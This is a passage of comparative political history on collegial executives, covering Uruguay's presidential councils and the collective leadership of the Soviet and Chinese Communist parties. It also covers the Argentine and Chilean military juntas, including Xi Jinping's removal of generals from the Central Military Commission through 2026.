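In July 1916 opponents of the council won the election for a constitutional convention, but six months later Batlle's supporters won the regular parliamentary election, so each side could obstruct the other. Batlle also let it be known that he might run for a third term, which made his opponents more willing to bargain. The two sides agreed to keep the president and add a council.

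### A president with an army and a council without one

The constitution of 1919 divided the executive between a president and a nine-member National Council of Administration. The president commanded the armed forces, appointed the ministers of war, foreign affairs and the interior, and chose police chiefs from lists that the council drew up. The council handled most other business, including finance, education, health and public works. Voters elected three councillors every two years, and the leading party took two of the three seats. Parliament settled disputes between the president and the council over who was responsible for what.

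The arrangement worked reasonably well in the prosperous 1920s. Gros Espiel, writing in *El Ejecutivo colegiado en el Uruguay* while the second council was in office, credits the first with pacifying the country, because parties that had fought over their disputes now debated them. The Blancos even won the council election of 1925, and their leader, Luis Alberto de Herrera, became the council's chairman.

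Peace between the president and the council depended on presidents with little ambition. Ortega (2019), in *El Consejo Nacional de Administración de la República Oriental del Uruguay (1919-1933)*, describes how Batlle's followers deliberately backed such candidates. Batlle died in 1929, the year the Depression began. Gabriel Terra won the presidency with the votes of Batlle's followers and took office in 1931, but he soon turned against them. The council went on founding state enterprises, including an oil refinery that took business from Standard Oil and Shell. Terra complained that the country had "too many administrations but no government".

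After the election of 1932, Batlle's followers held six of the nine council seats, although some of them sided with President Terra. The worst deadlock was therefore between the councillors and the president, rather than among the councillors. Early in 1933 Terra proposed a referendum on abolishing the council. The lawful procedure required two-thirds majorities in two successive parliaments, and his opponents blocked him. He then imposed emergency security measures, which parliament rejected. On 31 March he dissolved both parliament and the council, with the support of the smaller Colorado factions and Herrera's wing of the Blancos.

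The compromise of 1917 had left the army and the police with the president, whose power Batlle had wanted to abolish. Parliament was supposed to settle disputes between president and council, but it had no force of its own to use against the president. The Depression also brought down governments elsewhere in Latin America, so the divided executive may not be what made Uruguay's government vulnerable, but it helps explain why the president won the struggle.

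Terra's government persecuted opponents, though Ortega does not consider it a brutal dictatorship. Although power had passed to Terra alone, he still needed allies. His 1934 constitution reserved three ministries for the second-largest party and divided the Senate equally between the two factions that had backed the coup.

### Nine councillors and no president

Normal elections resumed in 1942, and Batlle's followers still wanted a council to govern without a president. In 1951 one of them, the newly elected president Andrés Martínez Trueba, unexpectedly proposed abolishing his own office. He stepped down after a year and took a seat on the new council, as Time's *Uruguay* reported.

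Some of his allies had less lofty motives and wanted to prevent Luis Batlle Berres, Batlle's popular nephew, from winning a second presidency. Herrera had fought the idea of a council for decades, but the Colorados had been in power since 1865 and he no longer expected to beat them from outside. He told a colleague that he meant to get into the neighbour's henhouse and eat some of the hens. Voters approved the change in December 1951 by 232,075 to 197,684, on a turnout of 37 per cent.

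The winning party took six seats on the National Council of Government and the runner-up took three. The chair passed each year to the next name on the winning party's list and carried no casting vote. Uruguayans joked that the president's only remaining power was to ring the bell. The council appointed ministers from outside its own ranks to run the departments, and for its first ten years it always chose them from the winning party. Parliament could force a minister out.

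Gros Espiel reports that the council decided about 90 per cent of its business unanimously, and that the majority never pushed a measure through simply because it had six votes to three. He also credits the system with allowing power to change hands. The Blancos won in 1958 for the first time in 93 years and won again in 1962. Their three seats on the council had given them a platform, although voters were also angry with the Colorados about the economy.

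Many supporters of the council hoped it would lead the main factions of both parties to govern together. Sacchi, in *Partidos, fracciones y gobierno en el segundo colegiado (1952-1966)*, tested this by examining the cabinets and the positions that factions took on important bills between 1955 and 1967. He found that the governments relied on their own party for votes. The largest faction provided the core of these votes, and the party's other factions usually supplied the rest, whether or not they had a seat on the council. He found no case of a faction from one party making a deal with a faction from the other. The unanimity that Gros Espiel describes probably reflects routine business, whereas Sacchi studied important bills.

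Sacchi's finding also suggests how a council could fail to reach decisions even when one party had a clear majority. A decision needed five votes. After the 1958 election, the six Blanco councillors came from two factions with three seats each, so each faction needed votes from the other or from the Colorados. If factions avoided deals across party lines in the council as they did in parliament, each Blanco faction could block the other's plans. In the previous council, by contrast, Batlle Berres's faction had held all six majority seats.

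### Wool prices and the blame for paralysis

Uruguay's economy depended on wool and meat exports. During the 1950s the world price of wool fell as synthetic fibres displaced it, and the country could no longer afford its welfare programmes and oversized public payroll. According to Country Studies' *Economic Crisis and Decline*, inflation exceeded 50 per cent a year between 1963 and 1967. Uruguay had a banking crisis in 1965, and the government imposed a state of siege.

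The council was slow to respond. Chasquetti describes long debates, constant lobbying and a divided parliament that repeatedly summoned ministers to explain themselves. Exchange-rate decisions need speed and secrecy, which Hamilton argued plural executives lack, and which are hard to achieve when several factions must agree first. But the council could act quickly when the task was clear. During violent transport strikes in 1952, it immediately asked parliament for special powers and restored order.

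Alisky, in *El rechazo del sistema de presidencia pluralista por los partidos políticos uruguayos*, compares how the council and the president who replaced it responded to advice from the International Monetary Fund. In 1959 the council studied the Fund's report for several weeks and then proposed very mild budget cuts. In 1967 President Óscar Gestido had a detailed austerity programme ready within two weeks. Yet the cost of living rose by 136 per cent that year, more than in any year under the council, and Gestido went through three cabinet crises in nine months. This suggests that slow decisions were not the main cause of Uruguay's trouble, though Gestido had inherited the economic crisis, and one bad year does not show that presidents manage inflation worse than councils.

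Gros Espiel, who counted himself among Batlle's opponents, admitted that a council made indecision more likely than a single president did. But he mostly blamed parties that lacked unity or coherent programmes, and predicted much the same results under any constitution until the parties changed. Chasquetti quotes another historian who calls the council an ideal scapegoat, since governments of both parties had failed. The council probably delayed painful measures, but it did not cause the fall in export earnings, and the party factions existed before it.

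### How the rules differed from Switzerland's

Uruguay never adopted the whole Swiss design:

| Rule | Switzerland | Uruguay, 1919–33 | Uruguay, 1952–67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven | Nine, alongside a president | Nine |
| Who elects them | Parliament | Voters | Voters |
| Party shares | Negotiated | Two-thirds and one-third, by law | Six and three, by law |
| Term | Four years, usually renewed | Six years, a third replaced every two | Four years, all replaced together |
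| Chair | Changes yearly, has a casting vote | Head of the latest winning list | Changes yearly within the winning party, no casting vote |
| Departments | Each member runs one | Ministers under the president or the council | Ministers under the council |
| Command of armed forces | No commander-in-chief in peacetime | President | Whole council |
| Removal by parliament | Not during the term | Impeachment only | Impeachment for councillors, censure for ministers |

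The most harmful difference between the Uruguayan and Swiss councils was probably their treatment of the minority. Unlike their Swiss counterparts, Uruguay's minority councillors after 1952 ran no departments and had more to gain from criticism. Their criticism also reached the public, because the council published a summary of its debates within hours of each meeting, whereas the Swiss council keeps its debates secret. Publishing the summaries let voters see what their government was doing, but it made it harder for councillors to back down or compromise.

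The method of election probably mattered too. A Swiss candidate needs votes from rival parties, but a Uruguayan candidate needed a high place on his own party's list, and party leaders could take the top places themselves. Batlle, Herrera and two other former presidents sat on the first council. Chasquetti says their quarrels fascinated the public but had little to do with the practical matters the council was supposed to settle.

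Uruguay was also a centralised state, so a party that lost the national government kept less power than a Swiss party with seats in the cantons. Altman (2008), in *Collegiate Executives and Direct Democracy in Switzerland and Uruguay*, concludes that similar institutions produced different results because the contexts differed. This is plausible, but the institutions also differed. Uruguay's experience is therefore only weak evidence against the Swiss design, though it is a warning against copying only part of it.

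### The return of the presidency and the coup of 1973

In 1958 voters rejected two proposals to bring back a single president, and in 1962 only 17 per cent of those voting supported another such proposal. By November 1966 almost every faction of both main parties wanted the change. Amílcar Vasconcellos, a presidential candidate who opposed it, asked people to keep the council, but to vote for him if they wanted a president.

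The change passed, but accounts disagree about the margin. Country Studies' *The Constitution* gives nearly 59 per cent, Ortega gives 47 per cent for the winning text, and Alisky estimates that about 48 per cent voted to keep the council. Ortega's figure may be a share of all registered voters, because under the rules Gros Espiel describes, a proposal needed support from more than half of those voting. The abolition was lawful in any case. The second council had lasted fifteen years, one year longer than the first, and no councillor had tried to take over.

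The new president had more power than those before 1952. He could send parliament urgent bills that became law automatically if it missed the deadline, and only he could propose laws on matters such as pensions and public jobs. Gestido died in December 1967, and his vice-president, Jorge Pacheco, took over. In 1973, under the next president, Juan María Bordaberry, the armed forces intervened in politics and the regime dissolved parliament. Janda (1980) records in *Uruguay* that Bordaberry stayed in office until the military removed him in 1976. Civilian rule returned in 1985.

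The restored presidency may have made the coup easier. The officers could keep a civilian at the head of the state by securing one man's cooperation. Under the old council they would have needed the cooperation of five members, so a faction with only four seats would not have been enough. Otherwise they would have had to abolish the council openly, which might have provoked more resistance.

But officers strong enough to close parliament could probably have closed a council too, as Terra did in 1933. The unrest had also begun before the presidency returned. The Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla movement, formed in 1962, and the council itself declared a state of siege in 1965. Chasquetti regards the 1967 design as a success because of how it has worked since 1985. Uruguay has had more than forty years of civilian government under that presidency, so a strong president alone was not enough to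 cause military rule.

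## Collective leadership in the Soviet Union and China

The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China gave supreme power to a committee, the Politburo, in which each member had one vote. In the Soviet Union, collective leadership lasted about five years after Lenin's death in 1924 and about four after Stalin's in 1953. It lasted longer after 1964, because Leonid Brezhnev rose above his colleagues slowly and without having any of them killed. In China, two successive leaders retired on schedule, but Xi Jinping had presidential term limits abolished in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022.

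### Who chose the Politburo

Formally, a party congress elected the Central Committee, a body of senior officials from across the country. The Central Committee elected the Politburo and the general secretary, who managed the party's staff. The general secretary had no legal authority over the rest of the Politburo, so the Politburo was a collegial executive in form. The Central Committee could remove Politburo members, which made it a third-party enforcer.

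In practice, the general secretary's staff appointed the provincial party chiefs, who in turn controlled who went to the congress. The general secretary could therefore fill the body that was supposed to supervise him. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022) notes that the historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power", in which leaders promote allies and get their support in return. The Medici had controlled Florence in a similar way, by influencing which names went into the purses from which officeholders were drawn.

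### Stalin's changing alliances

Stalin became general secretary in 1922. Lenin soon regretted it, and from his sickbed he dictated a note urging his comrades to remove Stalin from the post. When party leaders discussed the note in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev argued for keeping Stalin. They were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army to victory in the civil war.

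*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) traces the struggle that followed among the seven members of the Politburo. Few observers in 1924 would have called Stalin the most powerful of the seven. He first joined Zinoviev and Kamenev to stop Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. In 1925 he broke with Zinoviev and Kamenev and defeated them with the help of Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky, while Trotsky stayed out of the fight. Stalin then removed Trotsky, and in 1929 and 1930 he turned on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. Over the following decade he had five of his six former colleagues killed. The sixth, Tomsky, shot himself first.

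Stalin's appointments helped him at the party congress of December 1925. Kamenev told the delegates that Stalin could not unite the party's leadership, but the congress backed Stalin by 559 votes to 65. Almost all of the 65 came from Leningrad, where Zinoviev still ran the local party. Stalin soon replaced the Leningrad leaders too, and put his supporters into an enlarged Politburo. By the end of 1927, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky held only three of its nine seats. Stalin's six colleagues could have outvoted him at the beginning, but each thought somebody else was the greater danger.

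Trotsky remained in charge of the armed forces until January 1925 but never tried to use them against his rivals. Torigian observes that Communists dreaded a new Bonaparte, a soldier who would destroy the revolution from within. Trotsky's rivals already suspected him of wanting that role, so calling in the army would have proved them right.

### The arrest of Beria

In his last months Stalin seemed to be preparing to get rid of his oldest comrades. In October 1952 he attacked two of them, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, in front of the Central Committee, and replaced the Politburo with a 25-member Presidium. As he lay dying on 5 March 1953, his lieutenants cut the Presidium back to a small group without waiting for a party congress to approve. Georgy Malenkov became premier. Lavrenty Beria took charge of the interior ministry, which included the political police. Nikita Khrushchev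 had the weakest position of the main contenders. He became first secretary, the party's new title for its leader, only in September.

Beria tried hard to make friends. He freed Molotov's wife from prison, banned torture and proposed letting people live where they liked. Torigian finds few real disagreements over policy between Beria and his colleagues. The documents show that Beria's position on East Germany was close to Molotov's, although memoirs describe a furious quarrel about it. The reforms made him more threatening because they were popular. His colleagues also feared his listening devices and his files, which recorded what each of them had done under Stalin. Khrushchev and Malenkov avoided talking in Malenkov's home because they feared it was bugged, but later learned that nobody had been eavesdropping.

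The plotters could not simply vote Beria out, because his men might have arrested them first. They hid army officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, near the room where the Presidium was to meet on 26 June, and the officers seized Beria during the meeting. Tank divisions moved into Moscow in case his ministry tried to free him. Historians have found no official transcript, and the participants' accounts conflict. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, Malenkov lost his nerve and pressed a secret button to summon the officers before anybody had voted. Zhukov had the impression that some Presidium members thought he was carrying out a military coup.

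Party rules entitled Beria to be present when the Central Committee discussed expelling him, but it condemned him in his absence in July, and he had no chance to reveal what he knew about his accusers. The judges at his secret trial included Kirill Moskalenko, one of the generals who had arrested him. Beria was shot in December. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria had been planning a coup. Molotov later called the idea foolishness, but said he and others had believed Khrushchev's warning because there was no time to check it.

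### The failed vote of June 1957

The Presidium's members shared power for a while. When Chinese officials asked a Soviet delegation in 1954 who its top leader was, the delegates replied "collective leadership". Malenkov chaired meetings without interrupting people and tried to prevent a new personality cult. Khrushchev forced him out of the premiership in 1955 with Molotov's help, and then turned on Molotov.

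In May 1957 Khrushchev criticised Molotov in front of a gathering of writers and artists, many of whom were not party members. The next month, seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev as first secretary. Torigian argues that they objected mainly to his domineering and hasty way of working, since they had no common programme and several agreed with his policies. One of their aims was to have members take turns chairing meetings.

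Zhukov, who was now defence minister, refused to accept the majority's decision. He demanded a meeting of the Central Committee and used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow. The committee then overruled the Presidium majority for the first time. At the meeting Zhukov accused Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich of authorising the execution of 38,679 people during Stalin's purges, and read out the insults they had written on a condemned general's last letter. Khrushchev had directed repression in Ukraine under Stalin, but Zhukov did not bring documents about that.

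It is hard to say which side was following the rules. The Central Committee elected the first secretary, so it formally had the final say, but Torigian thinks Khrushchev departed further from established practice than his opponents did. Charles Bohlen, who had just stepped down as American ambassador in Moscow, concluded that collective leadership was a reality and that nobody had used or threatened force. Torigian calls him "almost completely wrong", because Khrushchev's opponents feared that the army would arrest them.

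Zhukov's support gave the Central Committee time to meet, but its members also had their own reasons to back Khrushchev. Many were provincial party chiefs whose careers he had advanced. Torigian gives more weight to prestige, and points out that Molotov was far better liked. According to a Soviet newspaper editor, Khrushchev thought that Molotov would have beaten him by 95 per cent to 5 in a popular vote. But only the Central Committee was voting, so Molotov's popularity in the country counted for less than Khrushchev's promotion of its members.

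Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov in October 1957 and became premier as well as party leader in 1958. He sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to manage a power station. Letting them live probably made the next challenge to him more likely, because it showed that trying to remove him and failing no longer meant death.

### Brezhnev's slow rise

In October 1964 the Presidium called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea and told him to retire. Brezhnev and the other plotters had quietly won over many members of the Central Committee, so Khrushchev could not appeal to it as he had in 1957. They also had the support of the head of the KGB, the political police, which provided Khrushchev's bodyguards. Torigian describes the KGB's role as decisive. Khrushchev gave in and lived on a state pension until he died in 1971.

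The Central Committee resolved that one person should not lead both the party and the government. Brezhnev became first secretary and Alexei Kosygin premier, and Nikolai Podgorny became head of state the following year. Brezhnev's post controlled party appointments, so the arrangement was balanced only on paper.

Brezhnev used these appointments to weaken his rivals gradually. The strongest was probably Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB whose friend Vladimir Semichastny now ran it. In 1967 the leadership replaced Semichastny with Yuri Andropov and moved Shelepin to the trade unions. Brezhnev pushed Podgorny out as head of state in 1977 and took the post himself. He never broke the 1964 rule, because he never became premier. Kosygin held that post until 1980, two months before he died.

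In return, Brezhnev gave officials the job security they had lacked under Stalin and Khrushchev. Many kept their posts for decades, and the average age of the Politburo rose to about seventy. By the early 1970s Brezhnev was clearly the leading figure, and his colleagues left him in office even when he was too ill to do the job properly. But he normally looked for agreement among the senior members, and the rivals he defeated lost only their posts. This is better described as partial consolidation than as a victory like Stalin's.

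### Mao's successors

Mao Zedong dominated the Chinese party so completely that no one on his Politburo could safely oppose him. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state and once Mao's expected successor, died in custody in 1969. Mao died in September 1976, having chosen Hua Guofeng as his heir. Within a month, Hua and his allies had the palace guards arrest the Gang of Four, a group of radicals that included Mao's widow. According to Torigian, they thought it too risky to put the matter to the Central Committee because the Gang had many supporters there.

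Hua soon held every important title: chairman of the party, premier and head of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. But within five years he had lost his power to Deng Xiaoping, a civil war veteran who had only just returned from his latest political disgrace. At an army celebration in August 1977, a giant portrait of Deng appeared on the stage and the whole audience stood and applauded. The party leadership issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked the notice.

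Many historians have seen Deng's victory over Hua as a win for reform, but Torigian argues that the two men differed little on policy. In his view, Hua was more willing to share power and deserves more credit for starting the reforms. He thinks Deng won because of his standing among the generals and because Hua had built his career during Mao's Cultural Revolution. Torigian also denies that Deng then led collectively, and quotes the party elder Li Rui, who called Deng "half a Mao Zedong".

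### Deng's rules and what they left out

Deng introduced rules meant to prevent another Mao. In a speech in August 1980 he criticised the concentration of power and the custom of holding office for life. The 1982 constitution limited the president and the premier to two consecutive five-year terms. The party set retirement ages for most officials and gave many elders seats on an advisory commission to persuade them to retire. Each member of the Politburo Standing Committee, an inner group of five to nine people, took charge of a field such as the economy or party organisation.

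The term limit covered the presidency, which is mostly ceremonial, but not the two posts that matter most, general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission. Deng himself did not follow the spirit of the rules. He never served as general secretary in these years, but he forced out two men who did, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. After he left the Standing Committee in 1987, the party's leaders secretly agreed to keep referring the most important questions to him.

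The rules worked better for Deng's successors. Jiang Zemin, who became general secretary in 1989, gave up that post in 2002 and the presidency in 2003. He kept the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission until 2004, which allowed him to keep influencing his successor, Hu Jintao. Hu handed over both the party and the army in 2012 and left the presidency the next year. This was the party's most orderly transfer of power, but it also meant Xi took office without a predecessor still in command of the army.

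An unwritten age limit also helped to turn over the top leadership. From 2002, leaders aged 68 or older at a party congress retired, while those aged 67 or younger could stay. Jiang had earlier applied such a limit selectively. At the 1997 congress he used an age limit of 70 to retire a rival, Qiao Shi, but stayed on himself at 71.

### Xi and the emptying of the military commission

In March 2018 China's parliament abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi did not need the change to stay in power, since no law prevented him from remaining general secretary, but it showed that he did not intend to leave on schedule. In October 2022 he began a third term as general secretary at the age of 69. Premier Li Keqiang was 67 and could have stayed on the Standing Committee under the old convention, but he left, and Xi filled the committee with his own associates.

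At the same congress Xi ignored the age limit for General Zhang Youxia as well, keeping him on the Central Military Commission at 72. The commission then had seven members:

| Member in October 2022 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, chairman | Remains in office |
| Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman | Lost his seat in August 2026; the party expelled him in September |
| He Weidong, vice-chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
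| Li Shangfu | Lost his post as defence minister in October 2023; the party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Lost his seat in August 2026; the party expelled him in September |
| Miao Hua | Lost his seat in June 2025; the party expelled him in October |
| Zhang Shengmin | Became vice-chairman in October 2025 and joined the Politburo a year later |

Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising, because he was second only to Xi in the military and, according to The Straits Times, his close ally (*China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026). In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating him and Liu Zhenli (CNA, *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission*, 2026). Their removal in August left the Central Military Commission with two active members (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals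 from supreme military command body*, 2026). On 21 September the Politburo approved the commission's reports on the two cases (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026).

The official charges are that the two men were "disloyal and dishonest to the Party" and took an enormous amount of money, according to Chinese state media quoted in AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026). Their cases are now with military prosecutors. No published evidence shows whether Xi acted against a real threat, a corrupt ally or a general who had become too powerful.

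The Central Committee met at the end of October. The Chinese text of its communiqué, 中国军网's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), confirms the expulsion of 33 people, about half of them in cases handled by the Central Military Commission. None of them sat on the Standing Committee, though Ma Xingrui, like Zhang Youxia, had been on the wider Politburo. The 2022 congress had elected 205 full members, and 162 attended the October meeting, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

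The communiqué names no new members of the Central Military Commission. This leaves Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who also helps run the military's internal discipline body, as its only members, according to ABC News's *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted generals have taken over key commands below them, but that acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many other senior posts. The next party congress is due in the second half of 2027, and observers widely expect Xi to take a fourth term.

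China's constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility, so the commission was never a council of equals, and the removal of generals from it is not an example of a collegial executive shrinking to one man. The removals matter because the army helped decide who ruled after Mao, and Xi has now removed the generals best placed to do so again. The collegial body was the Politburo Standing Committee, which Xi had already packed with allies in 2022. The October communiqué still tells party committees to follow their rules for collective decision-making and to regulate how their top officials use power. It also calls on the whole party to unite around the Central Committee with Xi "at its core".

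### Rules, or prestige and force

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik cited China as a dictatorship whose institutions restrained its leader. He argued that term limits and regular meetings make it easier for colleagues to notice when a leader is grabbing power. However, these institutions restrain the leader only while his colleagues are strong enough to punish him, which requires a rough balance between the factions.

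Torigian thinks the rules in both countries were too weak to settle who would lead. He says an institution needs clear rules and an impartial third party to enforce them, and finds that both Communist parties lacked these even after Stalin and Mao, when the case for collective leadership was strongest. He therefore expects personal prestige and compromising material to matter more in a power struggle than policies or favours. He also expects contenders to fight over which body makes the decision, and the army and police to choose whose orders to obey.

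He accepts that rules had some influence. Contenders tried to make their victories look legal. The plotters of 1953, for instance, spoke at first of detaining Beria because they had no criminal charge that would justify arresting him. Losers did not split the party, and generals acted only when civilian leaders invited them.

The evidence for Torigian's view is strongest for 1953 and 1976, when armed men arrested leading politicians before any proper debate. In a review, Shih calls *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* a major contribution, despite having argued elsewhere for studying elite politics with systematic data on networks instead of memoirs and interviews. Torigian's case studies rely partly on the memoirs of men who had strong reasons to lie, though he checks them against archives where he can.

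Torigian's explanation works less well for the struggles he did not study. In 1924 Trotsky had more prestige than Stalin and was in charge of the army, but he lost to Stalin, who controlled appointments. Compromising material played a part, since Stalin's side kept reminding the party of Trotsky's old quarrels with Lenin, but Lenin's note should have damaged Stalin even more. Brezhnev is harder still to explain this way. He had no great revolutionary record, and he kept power for eighteen years largely by giving officials what they wanted, which is close to the bargaining model that Torigian rejects.

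The theory is also flexible enough to explain almost any result after the fact. Molotov had more prestige than Khrushchev in 1957 and lost, which Torigian explains by the documents about the purges, Zhukov's wartime fame and his control of the army. This is plausible, but a theory with several causes that can outweigh one another needs a way to predict which will prevail.

China after 1989 at first seems to fit Svolik's theory better. Jiang and Hu both left office roughly when the rules and conventions required, and neither departure depended on one Politburo member arresting another. Xi then showed that China was less institutionalised than Svolik had thought. The theory can still account for this, because it predicts that rules will fail once a leader's colleagues can no longer punish him. Its weakness is that we usually learn the factions are no longer balanced only after someone has broken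 the rules.

Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert argue that a new leader is less likely to end power-sharing if retired leaders and party elders can still supervise him, according to a summary in Inkstick Media's *Archetypes of autocracy*. In 2012 Hu was too unpopular to keep any influence, and the elders who had held him in check in his early years were old and mostly retired. Xi could therefore consolidate power quickly, and Leber and his colleagues see his purges as a result of that power, not its source. Their theory rests on only three successions in China, but it explains why the same rules restrained Hu and not Xi. The elders had enforced the rules informally, and the party had created no other way to enforce them.

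## Councils whose members command their own troops

In some councils each member commands a separate armed force, so the others risk a fight if they try to remove him. Under this arrangement, Chile's commanders shared lawmaking for sixteen and a half years, and Argentina's three services shared a government for six. Similar arrangements between armed rivals in Sudan, South Sudan and Yemen broke down in less than six years, and in each case the members' forces fought one another.

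### Argentina's government in thirds

Argentina's commanders agreed on rules before they seized power in March 1976. General Juan Carlos Onganía, whom the armed forces had put in office in 1966, had ruled with little regard for the other commanders, and they did not want another president like him. According to *Construyendo instituciones autoritarias*, García Holgado's thesis comparing the Argentine and Chilean regimes, the leading officers would not have joined the coup without knowing how they could block their rivals. They had good reason to be suspicious, because army tanks had overrun a naval air base during a navy revolt in 1963.

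The commanders of the army, navy and air force formed a junta that stood above the president. Under the rules Canelo describes in *Los efectos del poder tripartito* (2012), most decisions needed two votes out of three, but choosing or removing a president needed all three. A commander could sit on the junta for at most three years. The services divided most other posts equally. Each supplied three of the nine officers on the commission that drafted laws and took two of the eight ministries, leaving two for civilians. They also divided up the trade unions and broadcasters they had taken over.

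Despite the equal shares, the army was the strongest service, with about 63 per cent of the troops to the navy's 25 and the air force's 12. It held the presidency and the interior ministry throughout. The rules required the president to be a retired officer without a seat on the junta, but Generals Jorge Videla and Leopoldo Galtieri each commanded the army and sat on the junta while president.

Even so, no general made himself permanent ruler. Videla left office in March 1981, and the junta removed his successor, Roberto Viola, before the end of the year. Emilio Massera, the navy's first representative, wanted to be president but had to give up his seat in 1978.

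Because power was divided, Argentina's military government could seldom follow one policy. In 1976 Videla created a planning ministry to coordinate the administration, but other parts of the government blocked its main bill, and he abolished the ministry two years later. Viola raised the number of ministries from eight to thirteen, partly to win over civilian politicians. García Holgado argues that the regime could not agree on a plan for the country's political future because so many officers could block decisions.

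The services did cooperate in repression, dividing the country into zones where joint forces operated under the army's lead. An official commission later documented almost 9,000 disappearances, and human rights groups put the number as high as 30,000. The junta's divisions did not protect its victims, because all three services regarded them as enemies.

Power-sharing broke down in June 1982, after Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands War. The army insisted on one of its own retired generals, Reynaldo Bignone, as president. The navy and air force had not agreed, and both withdrew from the government. They rejoined the junta in September, but Canelo notes that a new statute let the army commander appoint and dismiss the president by himself. This gave the largest service control of the presidency, but only until an elected president took office in December 1983.

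### How Pinochet became president but not sole lawmaker

Chile's commanders overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973 without having settled how they would govern. *The Constitution of the Exception* (Barros 2002) describes how the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police (the Carabineros) formed a junta within a day and claimed the supreme command of the nation. Nobody had defined what that meant or how they would divide it.

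At their first meeting, the four agreed to decide everything unanimously and to take turns as president of the junta. Gustavo Leigh of the air force had been a commander the longest, but they gave the first turn to Augusto Pinochet, saying that the army was the oldest service. García Holgado thinks the real reason was the army's much greater control over the country's territory.

Pinochet had joined the plot late, and several of his own generals had done more to organise it. He took control of army promotions and retirements and eased these men out. Meanwhile, an army-dominated staff committee drafted a statute for the junta that would have ended the rotation, introduced majority voting and given Pinochet a casting vote. On a junta of four, he would then have needed only one ally to pass any law.

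Leigh and José Toribio Merino, the navy commander, resisted. The statute the junta adopted in June 1974 made Pinochet head of the executive with no fixed term, but every law still needed all four members' votes. Unlike Chile's elected presidents, he could not dismiss the other commanders.

According to *El estatuto jurídico de la Junta de Gobierno* (1974), a legal commentary sympathetic to the regime, Pinochet could also conduct foreign relations alone. He had to consult his colleagues before choosing judges or deploying troops, but could ignore their advice. He needed their consent to appoint ministers or declare a state of siege over unrest at home. The commentary contrasts this with Peru, where the navy and air force commanders were merely ministers under an army president.

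In December 1974 Pinochet called Leigh to an urgent meeting, where the other three junta members had already signed a draft decree making Pinochet President of the Republic. Leigh gave in and signed. In April 1975 the junta set up legislative commissions under its individual members, with expert staff and fixed periods for examining bills. These commissions made it harder to rush a commander into signing something he had not read.

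These procedures did not save Leigh. In July 1978, after Leigh publicly called for a timetable for returning to civilian rule, Pinochet, Merino and the police chief, César Mendoza, declared him unfit to continue. Army troops surrounded air force bases, and most of the air force's generals left with him. The statute allowed the junta to replace a commander only if he died, resigned or became completely unable to serve, so his colleagues had interpreted it very broadly. Leigh's veto over laws did little to protect him once all the other members wanted him gone. But Pinochet needed the signatures of the navy and police commanders to remove him, and he did not gain command of the air force, which went to Fernando Matthei, who had the same veto as Leigh.

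### What the junta's minutes contain

Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, found records of the commanders in Chile's junta proposing amendments to laws and disagreeing with one another. He had begun his research with the view, found in most accounts of these years, that the junta was a rubber stamp in a one-man dictatorship, but he changed his mind in the archives. They held more than 300 volumes of files on how the junta made its laws. A retired officer also lent him verbatim minutes of the junta's meetings from 1973 to 1990.

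These records show that Pinochet tried again in the late 1970s to combine executive and lawmaking power, and that the navy and air force commanders stopped him. Barros reads the constitution of 1980 as the compromise that ended this dispute. It left Pinochet in office but preserved the junta and gave a constitutional court the power to overrule it. In 1985 the court decided that an independent electoral tribunal must supervise the 1988 plebiscite on whether the junta's candidate should have another eight years as president.

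Barros argues that law can bind a dictatorship if it is run by a council in which each member can block changes. The traditional objection, that a dictator can always change the law, applies in his view to one person or to a council whose members agree. Chile's armed services had been independent long before the coup. Each commander wanted rules to protect him from the others, and once those rules were in place, none could change them alone. Barros finds that before 1980 no institution limited the commanders when they agreed. The courts failed to protect people from the repression after the coup, and the regime killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people.

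Arturo Valenzuela, whom García Holgado quotes, saw the junta as a weak legislature. The unanimity rule also gave Pinochet a veto, so the others could not pass a law to reduce his powers. García Holgado accepts this but replies that Pinochet could not pass laws without them either. Barros was one of García Holgado's supervisors, so this is not independent support for Barros's view. The junta's minutes are strong evidence about lawmaking but weaker evidence about Pinochet's power as a whole, because they cannot record private threats and much of the repression did not depend on new laws.

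The plebiscite of 5 October 1988 was a harder test, because Pinochet was the candidate and he lost by 54.7 per cent to 43. In the days before the vote, informants had told American intelligence that he would use violence to stay in power. According to *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, the government cut off the other commanders from the official count that evening, so they had to rely on figures from the campaign against Pinochet. They insisted on seeing him, and on the way in Matthei told reporters that the opposition appeared to have won. The report describes this as a deliberate attempt to limit Pinochet's options.

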